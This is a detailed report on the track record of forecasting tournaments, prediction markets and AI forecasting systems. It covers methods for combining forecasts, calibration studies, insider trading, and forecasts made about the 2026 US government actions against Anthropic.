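Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets have a good record on political questions that are settled on a known date, especially in the last few weeks. There is much less evidence of their accuracy on decisions that officials can make on any day, which include most abrupt interventions. Unlike share prices, both methods give the probability of a ban directly.

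### How many opinions become one probability

In a tournament, each participant gives a probability for a defined question and can usually revise it until the question closes. The organiser scores everyone afterwards and combines the individual forecasts into one. The method of combining them matters most for unlikely events. If five people put the chance of a ban at 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%, the median forecast is 10% and the mean is about 19%.

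| Method | Combined forecast |
|---|---|
| Average | 19.4% |
| Median (the middle forecast) | 10% |
| Drop the highest and lowest, then take the geometric mean of the odds | 10.2% |

Metaculus, a large forecasting website, uses a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the third method, used by Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with strong records. It takes the geometric mean of the odds of the middle forecasts. Odds are a probability divided by one minus that probability, so 20% becomes 0.25. The three middle forecasts have odds of 0.053, 0.111 and 0.25. The cube root of their product is 0.1135, which converts back to a probability of 10.2%.

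Both the median and the trimmed method protect the forecast against one wild answer, but they also discard the answer of someone who knows more than the rest. If the 60% came from a person who had seen a draft of the order, the plain average would be the best of the three.

A prediction market combines opinions through trading in contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. If the price is 30 cents, someone who thinks the chance is 40% expects to gain 10 cents by buying a contract, which pushes the price up. Someone who thinks the chance is 20% sells, which pushes it down. The price settles where buying and selling balance, so people who bet more have more influence on it. The price is only roughly an average of traders' beliefs, because some traders like risk more than others.

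Prediction market prices become less reliable when a question will take a long time to resolve. Suppose a contract on an unlikely ban costs 5 cents and a trader thinks the true chance is 2%. Betting against the ban costs 95 cents and returns 98 cents on average, a gain of 3.2%. If the question closes in a year and a government bond pays 4%, the trader does better with the bond, and the price stays too high. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) discusses paying traders interest while they wait. Kalshi, a federally regulated American exchange, does this, but nobody yet knows whether it makes prices more accurate.

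### The intelligence agencies' tournament

The best evidence on what makes people good at forecasting comes from a tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five research teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities on hundreds of questions about world affairs, most of which resolved within a year. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and won easily. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report that the project beat IARPA's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. IARPA then dropped the other teams.

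The project randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions so it could measure the effect of each. About an hour of training on topics such as base rates improved accuracy by roughly 10% over the year. Volunteers who worked in teams were 23% more accurate than those who worked alone. The project called its top 2% of forecasters superforecasters. Their lead lasted into later years, so it was not only luck.

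Accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened, but more slowly for the best forecasters. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary volunteers looking 100 days ahead. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy fell towards chance by about five years out.

The project also compared a market with a tournament, in an experiment with more than 2,400 participants and 261 questions. Market prices were more accurate than a plain average of individual forecasts. They were less accurate than team forecasts combined by a method that gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then moved the result away from 50%. This adjustment helps because each forecaster has only part of the evidence and is therefore cautious, so their average is more cautious than their combined evidence justifies. The tournament method had its biggest advantage early in long-running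 questions, when a market is least reliable.

Most of these figures come from the project's own leaders, although IARPA set the questions and kept the scores. A more serious limitation for forecasting sudden government action is that IARPA chose events that were uncertain but already on people's minds. The tournament therefore measured how well people answer a question, and did not test whether anyone would have thought to ask it.

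### Metaculus

*FutureEval Spring Results*, a report on a Metaculus tournament, gives the platform's combined forecast an average "peer score" of 14.8 against individual users, where 0 means average accuracy. On a yes-or-no question, the peer score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability one forecaster gave to what happened and the probability another gave, averaged over all the other forecasters. A score of 14.8 means a ratio of e^0.148, or 1.16. If other users typically gave 50% to what happened, the combined forecast gave about 58%. The combined forecast has also ranked among the top ten users in every two-year period since 2016.

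Combining forecasts therefore beats nearly every individual forecaster, but a peer score does not measure how accurate the forecasts are in absolute terms. About 70% of questions on the site resolve no, so someone who knew only this and answered 30% every time would have an average Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for answering 50%.

### Are market prices calibrated?

Researchers can check markets in more detail because every trade has a price and, later, an outcome. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket and fitted a simple relationship:

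log odds of the event = a + b × log odds implied by the price

If prices are accurate, a is 0 and b is 1. When b is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, so contracts on likely events are too cheap and contracts on unlikely ones are too expensive. For political contracts on Kalshi between two days and a month before they closed, b was 1.83. Le calculates that a political contract priced at 70 cents a week before closing had about an 83% chance of paying out. If a is zero, the same calculation gives a 10-cent contract a chance of about 2%.

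A second method that does not assume a straight line gave a similar result, with a political price of 75 cents corresponding to 89%. Weather contracts near closing erred in the other direction, and 75 cents corresponded to 69%. These corrections are rough, since Le estimates that about half the variation in b between contract types is noise. The political category also combines elections with government policy, so the correction for policy alone could differ.

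Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) found in *Makers and Takers* that prices on over 300,000 Kalshi contracts were informative and became more accurate as closing approached. But cheap contracts won far less often than buyers needed to break even. Economists call this the favourite–longshot bias, and it has long been observed in horse-race betting.

How large the bias is depends on how one counts. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, studied 588 million Polymarket trades and calculated what buyers of contracts below 10 cents would have earned by holding them to the end:

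| How the trades are weighted | Return on contracts below 10 cents |
|---|---|
| Every dollar equally | −19.3% |
| Every contract equally | −6.3% |
| Every event equally | +4.1% |

The sign changes because one event can have dozens of contracts. An election with twenty candidates has at least nineteen losing contracts, most of them cheap. These count separately in the second row but as part of one event in the third. The first figure is also uncertain, since its confidence interval includes zero. For politics, though, cheap contracts lost money whether the researchers weighted by dollars or by contracts.

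A contract on whether a government will act against one named company may be even more overpriced. According to the trade publication InGame, a study of Kalshi's "single-name" contracts found that those trading around 46% resolved yes only 21% of the time. Some of these contracts are bets on whether a company will say a certain phrase, which people may buy for fun, so the gap could be smaller for a serious regulatory question.

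Prediction markets also need enough traders to be accurate. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compared market prices with poll-based models. The markets were more accurate than every model in the national presidential race, and Kalshi was also more accurate in the state and Senate races. Kalshi was less accurate in individual House districts, where its markets ran for only six days and attracted little money. Someone who relied on the polling site FiveThirtyEight to bet against Kalshi's prices on overall control of the House would have earned 32 cents per dollar. A market on a single export control order would probably be more like the House district markets than the presidential one.

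### Four decisions on technology policy

Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets have a small track record on AI policy. The best-documented case is SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of large AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, a day before his deadline.

Before Governor Newsom decided on SB 1047, the odds of a veto at one point stood at 75% in a market on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money. That market was linked from Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* Related markets put the bill's chance of becoming law at 26% and 23%. The odds of a veto were closer to even at another point, judging by a discussion thread called *Why do people think there’s a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*. Participants took 15% as the base rate for vetoes and wondered why the market was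 so far above it.

Some explanations in the thread were specific to Newsom, such as that he was a more visible target than the legislators and that anyone who wanted to be President would care about national politics. The traders were right to move away from the base rate, because the average bill on a governor's desk doesn't face opposition from Silicon Valley and senior members of the governor's own party. A 15% forecast of a veto would have had a Brier score of 0.72, a 50% forecast 0.25, and a 75% forecast 0.06. Still, one good forecast proves little about skill. The real-money market, Polymarket's *Will California pass SB 1047 AI safety bill*, was also small, attracting 519 traders and $554,000.

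The second case was a proposal in Congress to bar American states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The House passed it on 22 May 2025 as part of a budget bill. On 6 June, the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open opened the question *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision on 1 July, as The Markup reported in *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025).

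The vote was less predictable than it now looks. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn, an opponent, had agreed with Senator Ted Cruz to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some state laws. The deal collapsed during the voting session. A forecaster who gave the provision a substantial chance that weekend might have been reasonable.

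Forecasting sites often have to rewrite questions when legislation changes. On Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?*, one user asked whether the rewritten version of the provision would count. Metaculus opened *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025) on 30 June, one day before the vote, too late to give anyone a week's notice. The question later displayed a forecast of 0.1%, but only after the Senate had voted. A track record compiled from such final figures would greatly overstate the crowd's accuracy.

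The TikTok ban was hard to turn into a forecasting question. Congress gave TikTok's Chinese owner until 19 January 2025 to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline, and the app went offline for several hours. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law, and he extended the delay several times. "Will TikTok be banned by the end of January?" might resolve yes or no depending on whether the rules refer to the law, the outage or enforcement. Forecasters could see the legal deadline months ahead, but non-enforcement depended on Trump, who could announce or extend it at any time.

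The fourth decision was the delay of duties for high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and the EU adopted it shortly before the duties were due to apply. Conditions for forecasting were about as good as they get on a policy question, because forecasters had a text, a procedure and a deadline that gave every party a reason to decide in time.

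### Longer forecasts about AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that Tetlock co-founded, brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast risks from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The institute's later report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, scores their forecasts on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress.

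Only a small part of that tournament concerned government policy, but the error matters for forecasting interventions. The June 2026 directive came three days after Anthropic released a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. People who expect such models to arrive later than they do will also expect the resulting interventions too late, even if they understand governments very well.

The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of AI scientists, business leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The panel is too new for anyone to judge its longer-range forecasts, including those on policy. One of its forecasts may have underestimated AI progress. In February 2026, the panel's median superforecaster expected AI systems to beat superforecasters on a standard test by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually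 Said About ForecastBench*. AI systems matched superforecasters on that test within five months.

### Scheduled and unscheduled decisions

The average accuracy of political prediction markets mainly shows how well traders predict events whose dates are known in advance. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) covers every market that Polymarket settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. Elections accounted for 54% of the money in political markets and central bank decisions for another 13%. Military and defence markets, where events can happen at any time, accounted for 10%.

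Forecasts are likely to be less accurate for unscheduled decisions. A signing deadline gives somebody a reason to write the question and traders a date when they will get their money back. Legislators also say publicly how they will vote. Outsiders have none of this before an export control letter. Traders can also learn from their mistakes on elections and interest rate meetings because these recur, while a government has used export controls against an AI model once.

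Questions about timing are especially difficult. The collective looked at 56 Polymarket contracts on Israeli attacks on Yemen in September 2025. Single-day contracts had an average price of 10 cents, those covering up to a week 25 cents, and longer ones 43 cents. If a seven-day contract were correctly priced at 25 cents and the hazard rate were constant, the chance of an attack on any one day would be 1 − 0.75^(1/7), or 4%. The single-day contracts therefore look overpriced on average, which fits the general overpricing of unlikely events. The comparison is rough because the contracts cover different days and the median price of a single-day contract was 4 cents.

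For a lab or its customers, a market price on an event happening "by the end of the year" is therefore more trustworthy than one on it happening "this Friday". The record is informative about scheduled decisions, such as a veto or a court deadline. Forecasters can apply some of its general lessons to unscheduled decisions, for example by correcting low prices downwards, but they cannot assume the same accuracy.

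### Insiders make prices better and may go to prison

Military and defence markets are an important exception to the overpricing of unlikely events. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective examined 66,425 "longshot" bets, which it defined as at least $2,500 staked within an hour at a price of 35 cents or less. Across Polymarket, 14% of them won, compared with 25% in political markets and 52% in military and defence markets. A price of 35 cents implies a 35% chance of winning, so the buyers in military and defence markets did much better than the prices implied.

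The collective suspects insider trading. It divides political markets by who determines the outcome, and considers the risk highest when a small group inside an institution decides, because several people know the outcome in advance. Government interventions in AI labs fall into this category. The collective also found that successful bets in military markets were concentrated in the last twelve hours before a market closed, and that a few accounts won nearly every time.

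One report's case study is the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites on 21 June 2025. Polymarket had contracts on whether the US would strike by particular days. Traders placed 19 winning longshot bets on these contracts, worth $164,292. Eight accounts made $1.8 million between them, and four of these sold almost nothing before the end, as if they were sure of the outcome. Prices jumped hours before the strike.

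The evidence is suggestive, but parts of it are weaker than they look. The 25% win rate for political markets isn't suspicious by itself, because the bets were priced at up to 35 cents and could have averaged close to 25 cents. The timing result partly follows from the method, which counts back from the moment a market closed. A market on a strike closes early only if the strike happens, so late bets on yes in a market that closed early always win. Linked contracts also inflate the count. A single strike on Saturday settled the Saturday, Sunday and Monday contracts, so one good guess could win three times. The collective itself lists luck and mispricing as other explanations.

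Prosecutors have since supplied firmer evidence of insider trading. In April 2026 the US Justice Department charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a soldier who had helped plan the raid that captured Maduro, alleging that he used classified information to bet about $33,000 on Polymarket and made roughly $400,000. In May they charged a Google engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, in a second case. Law360's *A New Wave Of Prediction Market Risk Is About To Break* (2026), written by lawyers who advise companies, describes six new accounts that made $1.2 million in February by betting on the timing of strikes on Iran hours before they happened.

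Robin Hanson, an economist who helped develop the theory of prediction markets, thinks insiders should be allowed to trade. "You want the most accurate prices," he told Roytburg (2026) in *Kalshi and Polymarket are racing to ban insider trading*. He thinks markets exist to inform decisions, so the people who know most should move the price. He accepts that organisations may use contracts to protect their secrets, but does not think everyone else should have a duty to help them. He suggests that any law barring officials from trading should, by the same logic, bar them from talking to reporters.

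The comparison with reporters suits AI interventions, because leaks to the press provided most of the public warning in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. But reporters can check a leak, ask the other side and withhold details that would endanger someone, whereas a market price moves without any of these safeguards. Senator Elissa Slotkin, who co-sponsored a bill to stop government employees from trading, called the alleged Maduro bet an operational risk. Hanson does not dispute the risk and describes the matter as a trade-off.

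Even if Hanson is right about accuracy, insiders give outsiders limited early warning. He estimates that half of a share's movement on major company news comes before the announcement, and that insiders cause half of that. When the US restricts exports, only about a fifth of the fall in suppliers' shares seems to come before the announcement. Insiders on prediction markets also tend to bet late, since plans can change and an early bet ties up money. A price jump six hours before an order would help a trader, but it would leave a hospital or bank that relies on the lab's model little time to respond.

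Forecasters should also check who caused a sudden price jump, because it may reflect one person's judgement rather than a crowd's. Some traders run software that looks for suspected insiders and copies their bets, so one large bet by someone who is merely confident can set off many others.

Rules against insider trading may now be removing inside information from market prices. Kalshi requires government identification, and in April it fined and suspended three candidates for Congress who had bet on their own races. Polymarket tightened its rules in March, although its users trade through accounts without verified names. By June, members of both parties had introduced bills against trading by officials. If these efforts work, prices will contain less inside information than they did in 2025 and early 2026, and a track record from those years will overstate how much warning markets can give.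 One of the bills, the BETS OFF Act, would ban betting on government actions, which would leave forecasters without market prices for these events.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on standard questions. The usual test is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. In an earlier update, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the institute reported Brier scores of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters. It expected models to match superforecasters in late 2026.

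Parity came a little earlier than expected. In July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the institute announced that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. These questions are a harder test than the benchmark's others, which use economic and other data series and reward looking up numbers.

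Good Judgment, which grew out of the tournament project and sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems were being compared with human forecasts that had not been updated since 2024. The institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for this becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Dominus (2026) also objected, in *The Copier Line*, that ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price when it asks them a market question. Of 527 forecasters tested by August, 442 had done worse than if they had repeated that price, and none had demonstrably done better. The second objection matters more than the first for abrupt interventions, because they often have no market price to copy.

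Metaculus avoids the first problem by having people and AI systems, called bots, answer the same new questions. Questions in its spring 2026 tournament ranged from petrol prices to whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May. Ten professional forecasters had three days for each question, and the bots had an hour and a half. On yes-or-no questions, Metaculus compared the median forecast of the ten professionals with that of the ten best bots, and it used similar methods for the others. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for six seasons. The last column converts them into how much more probability the professionals gave to the actual outcome, as a geometric average.

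| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Professionals' advantage in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 12% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 9% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 19% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | 22% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% |

The differences in the last two seasons are too small to distinguish from chance. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot. Adding more bots made the bot team worse, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08 against the professionals. Averaging dozens of cheap AI forecasts may therefore reduce accuracy.

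In late August 2026, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, including first place. The tournament is open to everybody. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with one of the companies that make such agents, thinks they are close to competing with the best human forecasters, having argued a year earlier that they could not. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, and that ordinary chatbots are about six months behind the specialised systems.

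For forecasting government interventions, the main advantages of AI systems are probably lower cost and wider coverage. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, and markets cover only topics that enough people want to bet on. An AI system can answer the same question about every lab and every agency each morning. Alexander points out that nobody yet knows how well such systems handle conditional questions, such as how likely a ban would be if a lab refused a government's demand. Forecasters need answers to these questions when a dispute becomes public.

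The bots may also be too inclined to predict inaction. In its standard prompt, Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is sound advice when two-thirds of the questions resolve no, but excessive caution about rare events barely affects the Brier score. A bot that gave 1% to interventions with a true chance of 5% would score only 0.0016 worse per question on average, far too small a difference to detect in any of these tournaments.

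## What did forecasters say about the 2026 actions against Anthropic?

Two or three days before the Pentagon announced its designation of Anthropic, prediction market traders put the chance at about 16%. Nobody appears to have published a probability for the June export control directive before it arrived. Forecasters did more work after each action became public, mostly on how long it would last. Several of those forecasts turned out right or wrong because of a single word in the question.

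### The week of the ultimatum

Press reports made the threat of designation public on 16 February. Sentinel, a group of forecasters who publish weekly odds on global risks, discussed it on 23 February, the day before Hegseth's ultimatum. The group gave no probability that the designation would happen, but it forecast Anthropic's value at the end of 2026, with a 90% range from about zero to $1.8 trillion (Sempere, 2026, *Sentinel Global Risks Watch*). Some members put a designation strict enough to destroy the company among the worst 5% of scenarios, while others thought Anthropic would survive or that the Pentagon would never enforce the designation so harshly.

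The group was skilled at forecasting but did not publish odds on this question. In the same issue, it gave a 66% chance that the US would strike Iran by the end of March, when Polymarket traders put the chance at 20.5%. The strikes came five days later.

*Anthropic and the Department of War*, by the newsletter writer thezvi (2026), gives the clearest odds from the period between the ultimatum and the announcement. It quotes prediction markets without naming them. Traders gave a 14% chance that Anthropic would comply, 16% that the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and 23% that the government would use the Defense Production Act against it. The remaining 47% or so covered other outcomes, such as an extension, a compromise or cancellation of the contract.

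The 16% forecast for designation has a Brier score of 0.71, against 0.25 for a 50% forecast. Traders made two mistakes, which raised the score by about the same amount. They thought Hegseth would probably carry out neither threat, and they thought he was more likely to use the Defense Production Act than designation. If they had kept the same total of 39% and put all of it on designation, the score would have been 0.37. If they had raised the total to 80% and kept the same split, designation would have had 33% and the score would have been 0.45.

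The reasoning behind the low number was reasonable. thezvi thought the Pentagon had probably dropped the idea of designation and moved on to the Defense Production Act, because designation would hurt the Pentagon's own contractors and cancelling a $200 million contract would end the dispute with much less damage. But this argument assumed that officials would act sensibly, and the Pentagon's request that week for contractors to assess their reliance on Claude suggested that it was still considering designation. thezvi also hesitated to write about the dispute, for fear that attention would make the threats more likely. If that fear is justified, public forecasts can affect the outcome, though nobody could measure the effect from one case.

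A forecast with a bad score can still be useful to a customer. Suppose a defence contractor would pay $1 million to prepare a replacement for Claude and would lose $10 million if it had to remove Claude unprepared. Preparing is worthwhile if the probability of removal exceeds 10%, so a forecast of 16% was high enough.

### A post on X is not a designation

Manifold's *What will happen between Anthropic and the Pentagon?* (2026) was open by 23 February and included the option "Anthropic is designated as a supply chain risk". The option resolved yes after Hegseth's post on 27 February. A user then pointed out that, according to Anthropic, the government had not "formally adopted" the designation. The market's creator agreed the question was ambiguous and had a moderator undo the resolution. Under the new rule, the option would resolve yes only after someone reported that the government had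 filed the legal paperwork. When the option reopened, it traded at 97%.

A trader who bought yes at a low price on 26 February was therefore right at first, then briefly not yet right, and right again within a week or so, when the formal notice arrived.

Manifold's *Outcomes of the Anthropic vs. US government feud?* (2026), a much larger market with 579 traders, had the same trouble. One user complained that its designation option had resolved too early, and estimated a chance of about 15% that a formal designation would never come. Another user then added a stricter option, "officially issued". It required an entry on the government's public list of excluded contractors, or a published rule, contract clause or procurement memo telling contractors to stop using Anthropic. Press releases did not count. The option's author reserved the right to bet on it.

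On 5 March the Pentagon announced that it had designated Anthropic. The market's author ruled that this still did not meet the criteria, because the letter was unpublished and nothing yet legally stopped contractors from using Claude. The option traded at 86% in late March. In April, after a judge had suspended the designation, one user asked why there would be an injunction against something that had not been issued. The author replied on Manifold that the criteria remained unmet.

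In the first week of March, the question "Has the Pentagon designated Anthropic?" had three reasonable answers, depending on whether a post, a letter or contracting paperwork counted. *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (Arms Control Today, 2026) dates the designation to 4 March, while Polymarket's rules use 5 March, so the outcome of a contract closing on 4 March would have been disputed.

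Another option in the large Manifold market was that an injunction would be granted and then survive for six months. Traders put it at 61% in late March, although open options were due to resolve on 1 July unless their rules provided otherwise, and an injunction granted in late March could not be six months old by then. Traders presumably expected somebody to extend the deadline.

### First odds on how long it would last

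On 2 March, before any formal designation existed, Sempere reported a 72% chance that the designation would be reversed by the end of 2027. The implied 28% chance of survival matches the figure Astral Codex Ten reported from prediction markets that day. Both forecasts rested largely on the expectation that Anthropic would win in court. Sentinel's members also thought Anthropic might reconcile with the administration.

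The group also forecast what would happen if the designation survived. It gave Anthropic a 34% chance of raising money at a higher valuation by the end of 2026 and a 24% chance of collapsing by the end of 2027. Individual estimates of the chance of collapse ranged from 5% to 50%.

With a spread like that, the method of averaging starts to matter. Sentinel takes the geometric mean of its members' probabilities and prints the lowest and highest beside it. Suppose there were only two forecasters, at 5% and 50%:

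- Asked about collapse, their geometric mean is √(0.05 × 0.50), or 16%.
- Asked about survival, they would answer 95% and 50%, and the geometric mean is √(0.95 × 0.50), or 69%, which implies a 31% chance of collapse.

The same two people's combined forecast is therefore 16% or 31%, depending on whether the question asks if the event will happen or if it won't. Using the geometric mean of the odds avoids this. The effect on the 72% figure is only a percentage point or two, because the answers ranged from 65% to 80%.

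A reader objected that the end of 2027 was too late a horizon because the uncertainty would cause harm much sooner, and suggested asking whether the designation would be annulled within about two months. Sentinel agreed and explained that its forecasters had been thinking about whether the courts would prove Anthropic right. The two-month question would also have been hard to resolve, because nobody on 2 March was asking about two designations, and by early May a court had suspended one and left the other in force.

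### The simulation of 12 March

For its spring tournament, Metaculus asked more carefully whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May 2026. On 12 March, its users put the probability at 50%. That day, a forecaster published a detailed alternative forecast of 43%, based on 200,000 simulated runs of the court cases. Metaculus was paying the forecaster $1,000 to compete against its users, rising to $3,500 for beating their forecast.

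The forecaster began with precedents. Starting in 2021 the Pentagon had put well over a hundred companies on lists of firms linked to China's military, and six of them had sued:

| Company | Asked a judge for emergency relief? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi (phones) | Yes | Granted on day 39; Pentagon withdrew the listing |
| Luokung (digital maps) | Yes | Granted on day 62; Pentagon did not list it again |
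| AMEC (chipmaking equipment) | Yes | Pentagon removed it before a ruling |
| YMTC (memory chips) | Yes, in December 2025 | Still pending in March 2026 |
| DJI (drones) | No | Lost after 18 months |
| Hesai (laser sensors) | No | Lost after 18 months |

All three companies that sought emergency relief and got an answer came off the list. Another 127 companies never sued. Laplace's rule, a standard way to estimate a probability from such a short record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so three successes out of three become four out of five, or 80%. The simulation used a similar figure, 83%, for the chance that the California court would grant relief. The forecaster had another reason for optimism, since Judge Lin had granted a preliminary injunction on a similar legal theory in an earlier case and an appeals court had upheld her reasoning.

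These precedents are a biased sample, because a company that pays lawyers to seek emergency relief probably has a better case than one that doesn't. The 3 out of 3 success rate therefore overstates the chances of a typical listed company, but Anthropic had also sought emergency relief, so it belongs in the same group as the three that won. Timing was a more serious worry, because the 1 May deadline fell 53 days after Anthropic filed its lawsuits. Xiaomi won in less time than that, but Luokung took longer. The forecaster expected a faster ruling because Judge Lin had set a hearing for 24 March.

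What the precedents could not supply was any guide to Anthropic's unusual position. It faced two designations, under sections 3252 and 4713, in two courts, and the Metaculus question would resolve no only if both designations were blocked. The simulation therefore needed more inputs:

- a 45% chance that an order from the California court would reach the section 4713 designation as well;
- a 70% chance that the D.C. Circuit would grant relief against section 4713, with a ruling most likely around 30 March;
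- about a 22% chance that higher courts would put a block on hold while the government appealed;
- about an 8% chance that the government would withdraw the designation itself, mostly after losing in court.

Most of the result can be reproduced by hand. If the two courts decide independently, the chance that California blocks only section 3252 and the D.C. Circuit gives no relief is 0.83 × 0.55 × 0.30, or 13.7%. The other paths to a yes work in the same way:

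| Path to "still designated on 1 May" | By hand | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| California blocks section 3252 only, D.C. Circuit gives no relief | 13.7% | 13% |
| California refuses relief, D.C. Circuit grants it | 0.17 × 0.70 = 11.9% | 12% |
| Both courts refuse | 0.17 × 0.30 = 5.1% | 5% |
| Courts block it, but a higher court suspends the block | | 12% |
| Neither court rules in time | | 1% |
| Total | | 43% |

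The first row describes what happened. Judge Lin suspended only the section 3252 designation, two days after the hearing, and the D.C. Circuit left the other designation in force. Under the rules as the forecaster described them, the answer is therefore yes. In the simulation, this was the most likely path to a yes and the one most other forecasters seemed to be missing.

Giving 13% to the path that came true was not a bad forecast, because the outcome could arrive in five ways. Scoring uses the overall probability, and the community did slightly better on that. The simulation's 43% has a Brier score of 0.32, against 0.25 for the community's 50%. On the logarithmic scale that Metaculus uses for peer scores, the simulation scored about 15 points lower (100 × ln(0.43/0.50)). It is hard to know how much credit the community deserves, because its 50% could reflect either careful thought about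 the two statutes or a default guess.

The weakest input was probably the 70% for the D.C. Circuit. That court gave great weight to the military's needs during an active conflict, and the precedents from the lists of Chinese companies did not address wartime. Replacing the 70% with 30% gives about a 59% chance of a yes. Lowering the 45% to 10% instead gives about 51%. So there was more doubt about whether a second court would agree with Judge Lin than about whether her order would extend to the second statute.

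### How a model can be wrong by 29 points

The forecaster's first version of the simulation gave only 14%. It assumed that either court could rule on both designations. In that case, the designations would survive mainly if a higher court stepped in or if both courts refused relief, which had a 5% chance under the later inputs. The result rose to 43% when the forecaster realised that each court could probably deal with only one statute.

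By comparison, moving the expected date of the California ruling from 16 to 30 days after filing changed the result from 42.6% to 42.4%. A test like this shows how much a forecast depends on the numbers in a model, but it can't detect errors in the model's structure. Here, a mistake about which court hears which case affected the result over a hundred times more than the two-week delay did.

In the first version, the forecaster had complained that Metaculus users weren't thinking hard about processes with several steps. The forecaster withdrew most of that complaint and promised to defer to the crowd a bit more in future. Deferring had already reduced the error, because the forecast entered on Metaculus was always a blend of the model's number and the community's, and it never fell below 23%. The Brier score would have been 0.74 at 14% and 0.59 at 23%.

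The forecaster also gave a 91% chance that Anthropic would remain effectively shut out of federal business on 1 May even if it won in court, reasoning that the President's order was a separate instrument and that no contracting officer would want to be first to sign a new deal while the White House was hostile. This forecast is much harder to score. The reported use of Mythos by the National Security Agency and NASA counts against it. But OECD's *Pentagon Maintains Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk Despite Legal Ruling* (2026) records that the Pentagon was still classifying Anthropic as a risk in September, after Judge Lin had ruled its earlier actions illegal. At the Pentagon, at least, the legal win did not bring a practical one, much as the forecaster expected.

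### Odds on removal, from May onwards

Polymarket's *Anthropic's “supply chain risk” designation removed by...?* (2026) opened at the end of April, with the chance of removal by 31 May at 21%. Under the fuller rules given on Accrue's *Anthropic's “supply chain risk” designation removed by...?* (2026), the designation counted as removed only if the executive branch reversed it or a court struck it down in a final ruling. A preliminary injunction did not count, so Judge Lin's order of 26 March did not qualify as removal on Polymarket, although it was half of what Metaculus needed to resolve its question as no.

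Prices in this market were erratic. On 1 May, the implied chance of removal by 8 May was 6%, down 27.5 percentage points in a day, according to the price tracker Orrery (2026). It had therefore been about 33% on 30 April, higher than the same market's 21% for removal by the end of May. These prices were inconsistent, because any removal by 8 May would also be a removal by the end of May. The most likely explanation is that a new contract with few traders had not yet settled at a stable price, and only $1,748 had been traded on the May contract. No removal had happened by either date.

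Traders also overrated Anthropic's chances in two longer-running questions, though not by much. On Manifold's *Will the DC Circuit rule for Anthropic on the merits* (2026), only nine traders took part, and they put the chance of a win by 31 August at 55%. The court had not ruled by then, and in September it ruled against the company. A Polymarket contract on a deal between Anthropic and the Pentagon by 30 June traded at 23% on 18 May, according to Orrery. In March, the price for a deal by 1 May had been about 14%. No deal was reached by either date.

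The most recent and most pessimistic forecast comes from FutureSearch (2026), a company whose AI system writes forecasts. It gives an 11% chance that both designations will be formally gone by 21 May 2027. It also estimates about a 90% chance that Judge Lin's ruling on section 3252 will survive the government's appeal until then. Dividing 11% by 90% gives about a 12% chance that the section 4713 designation will also be gone if the ruling survives.

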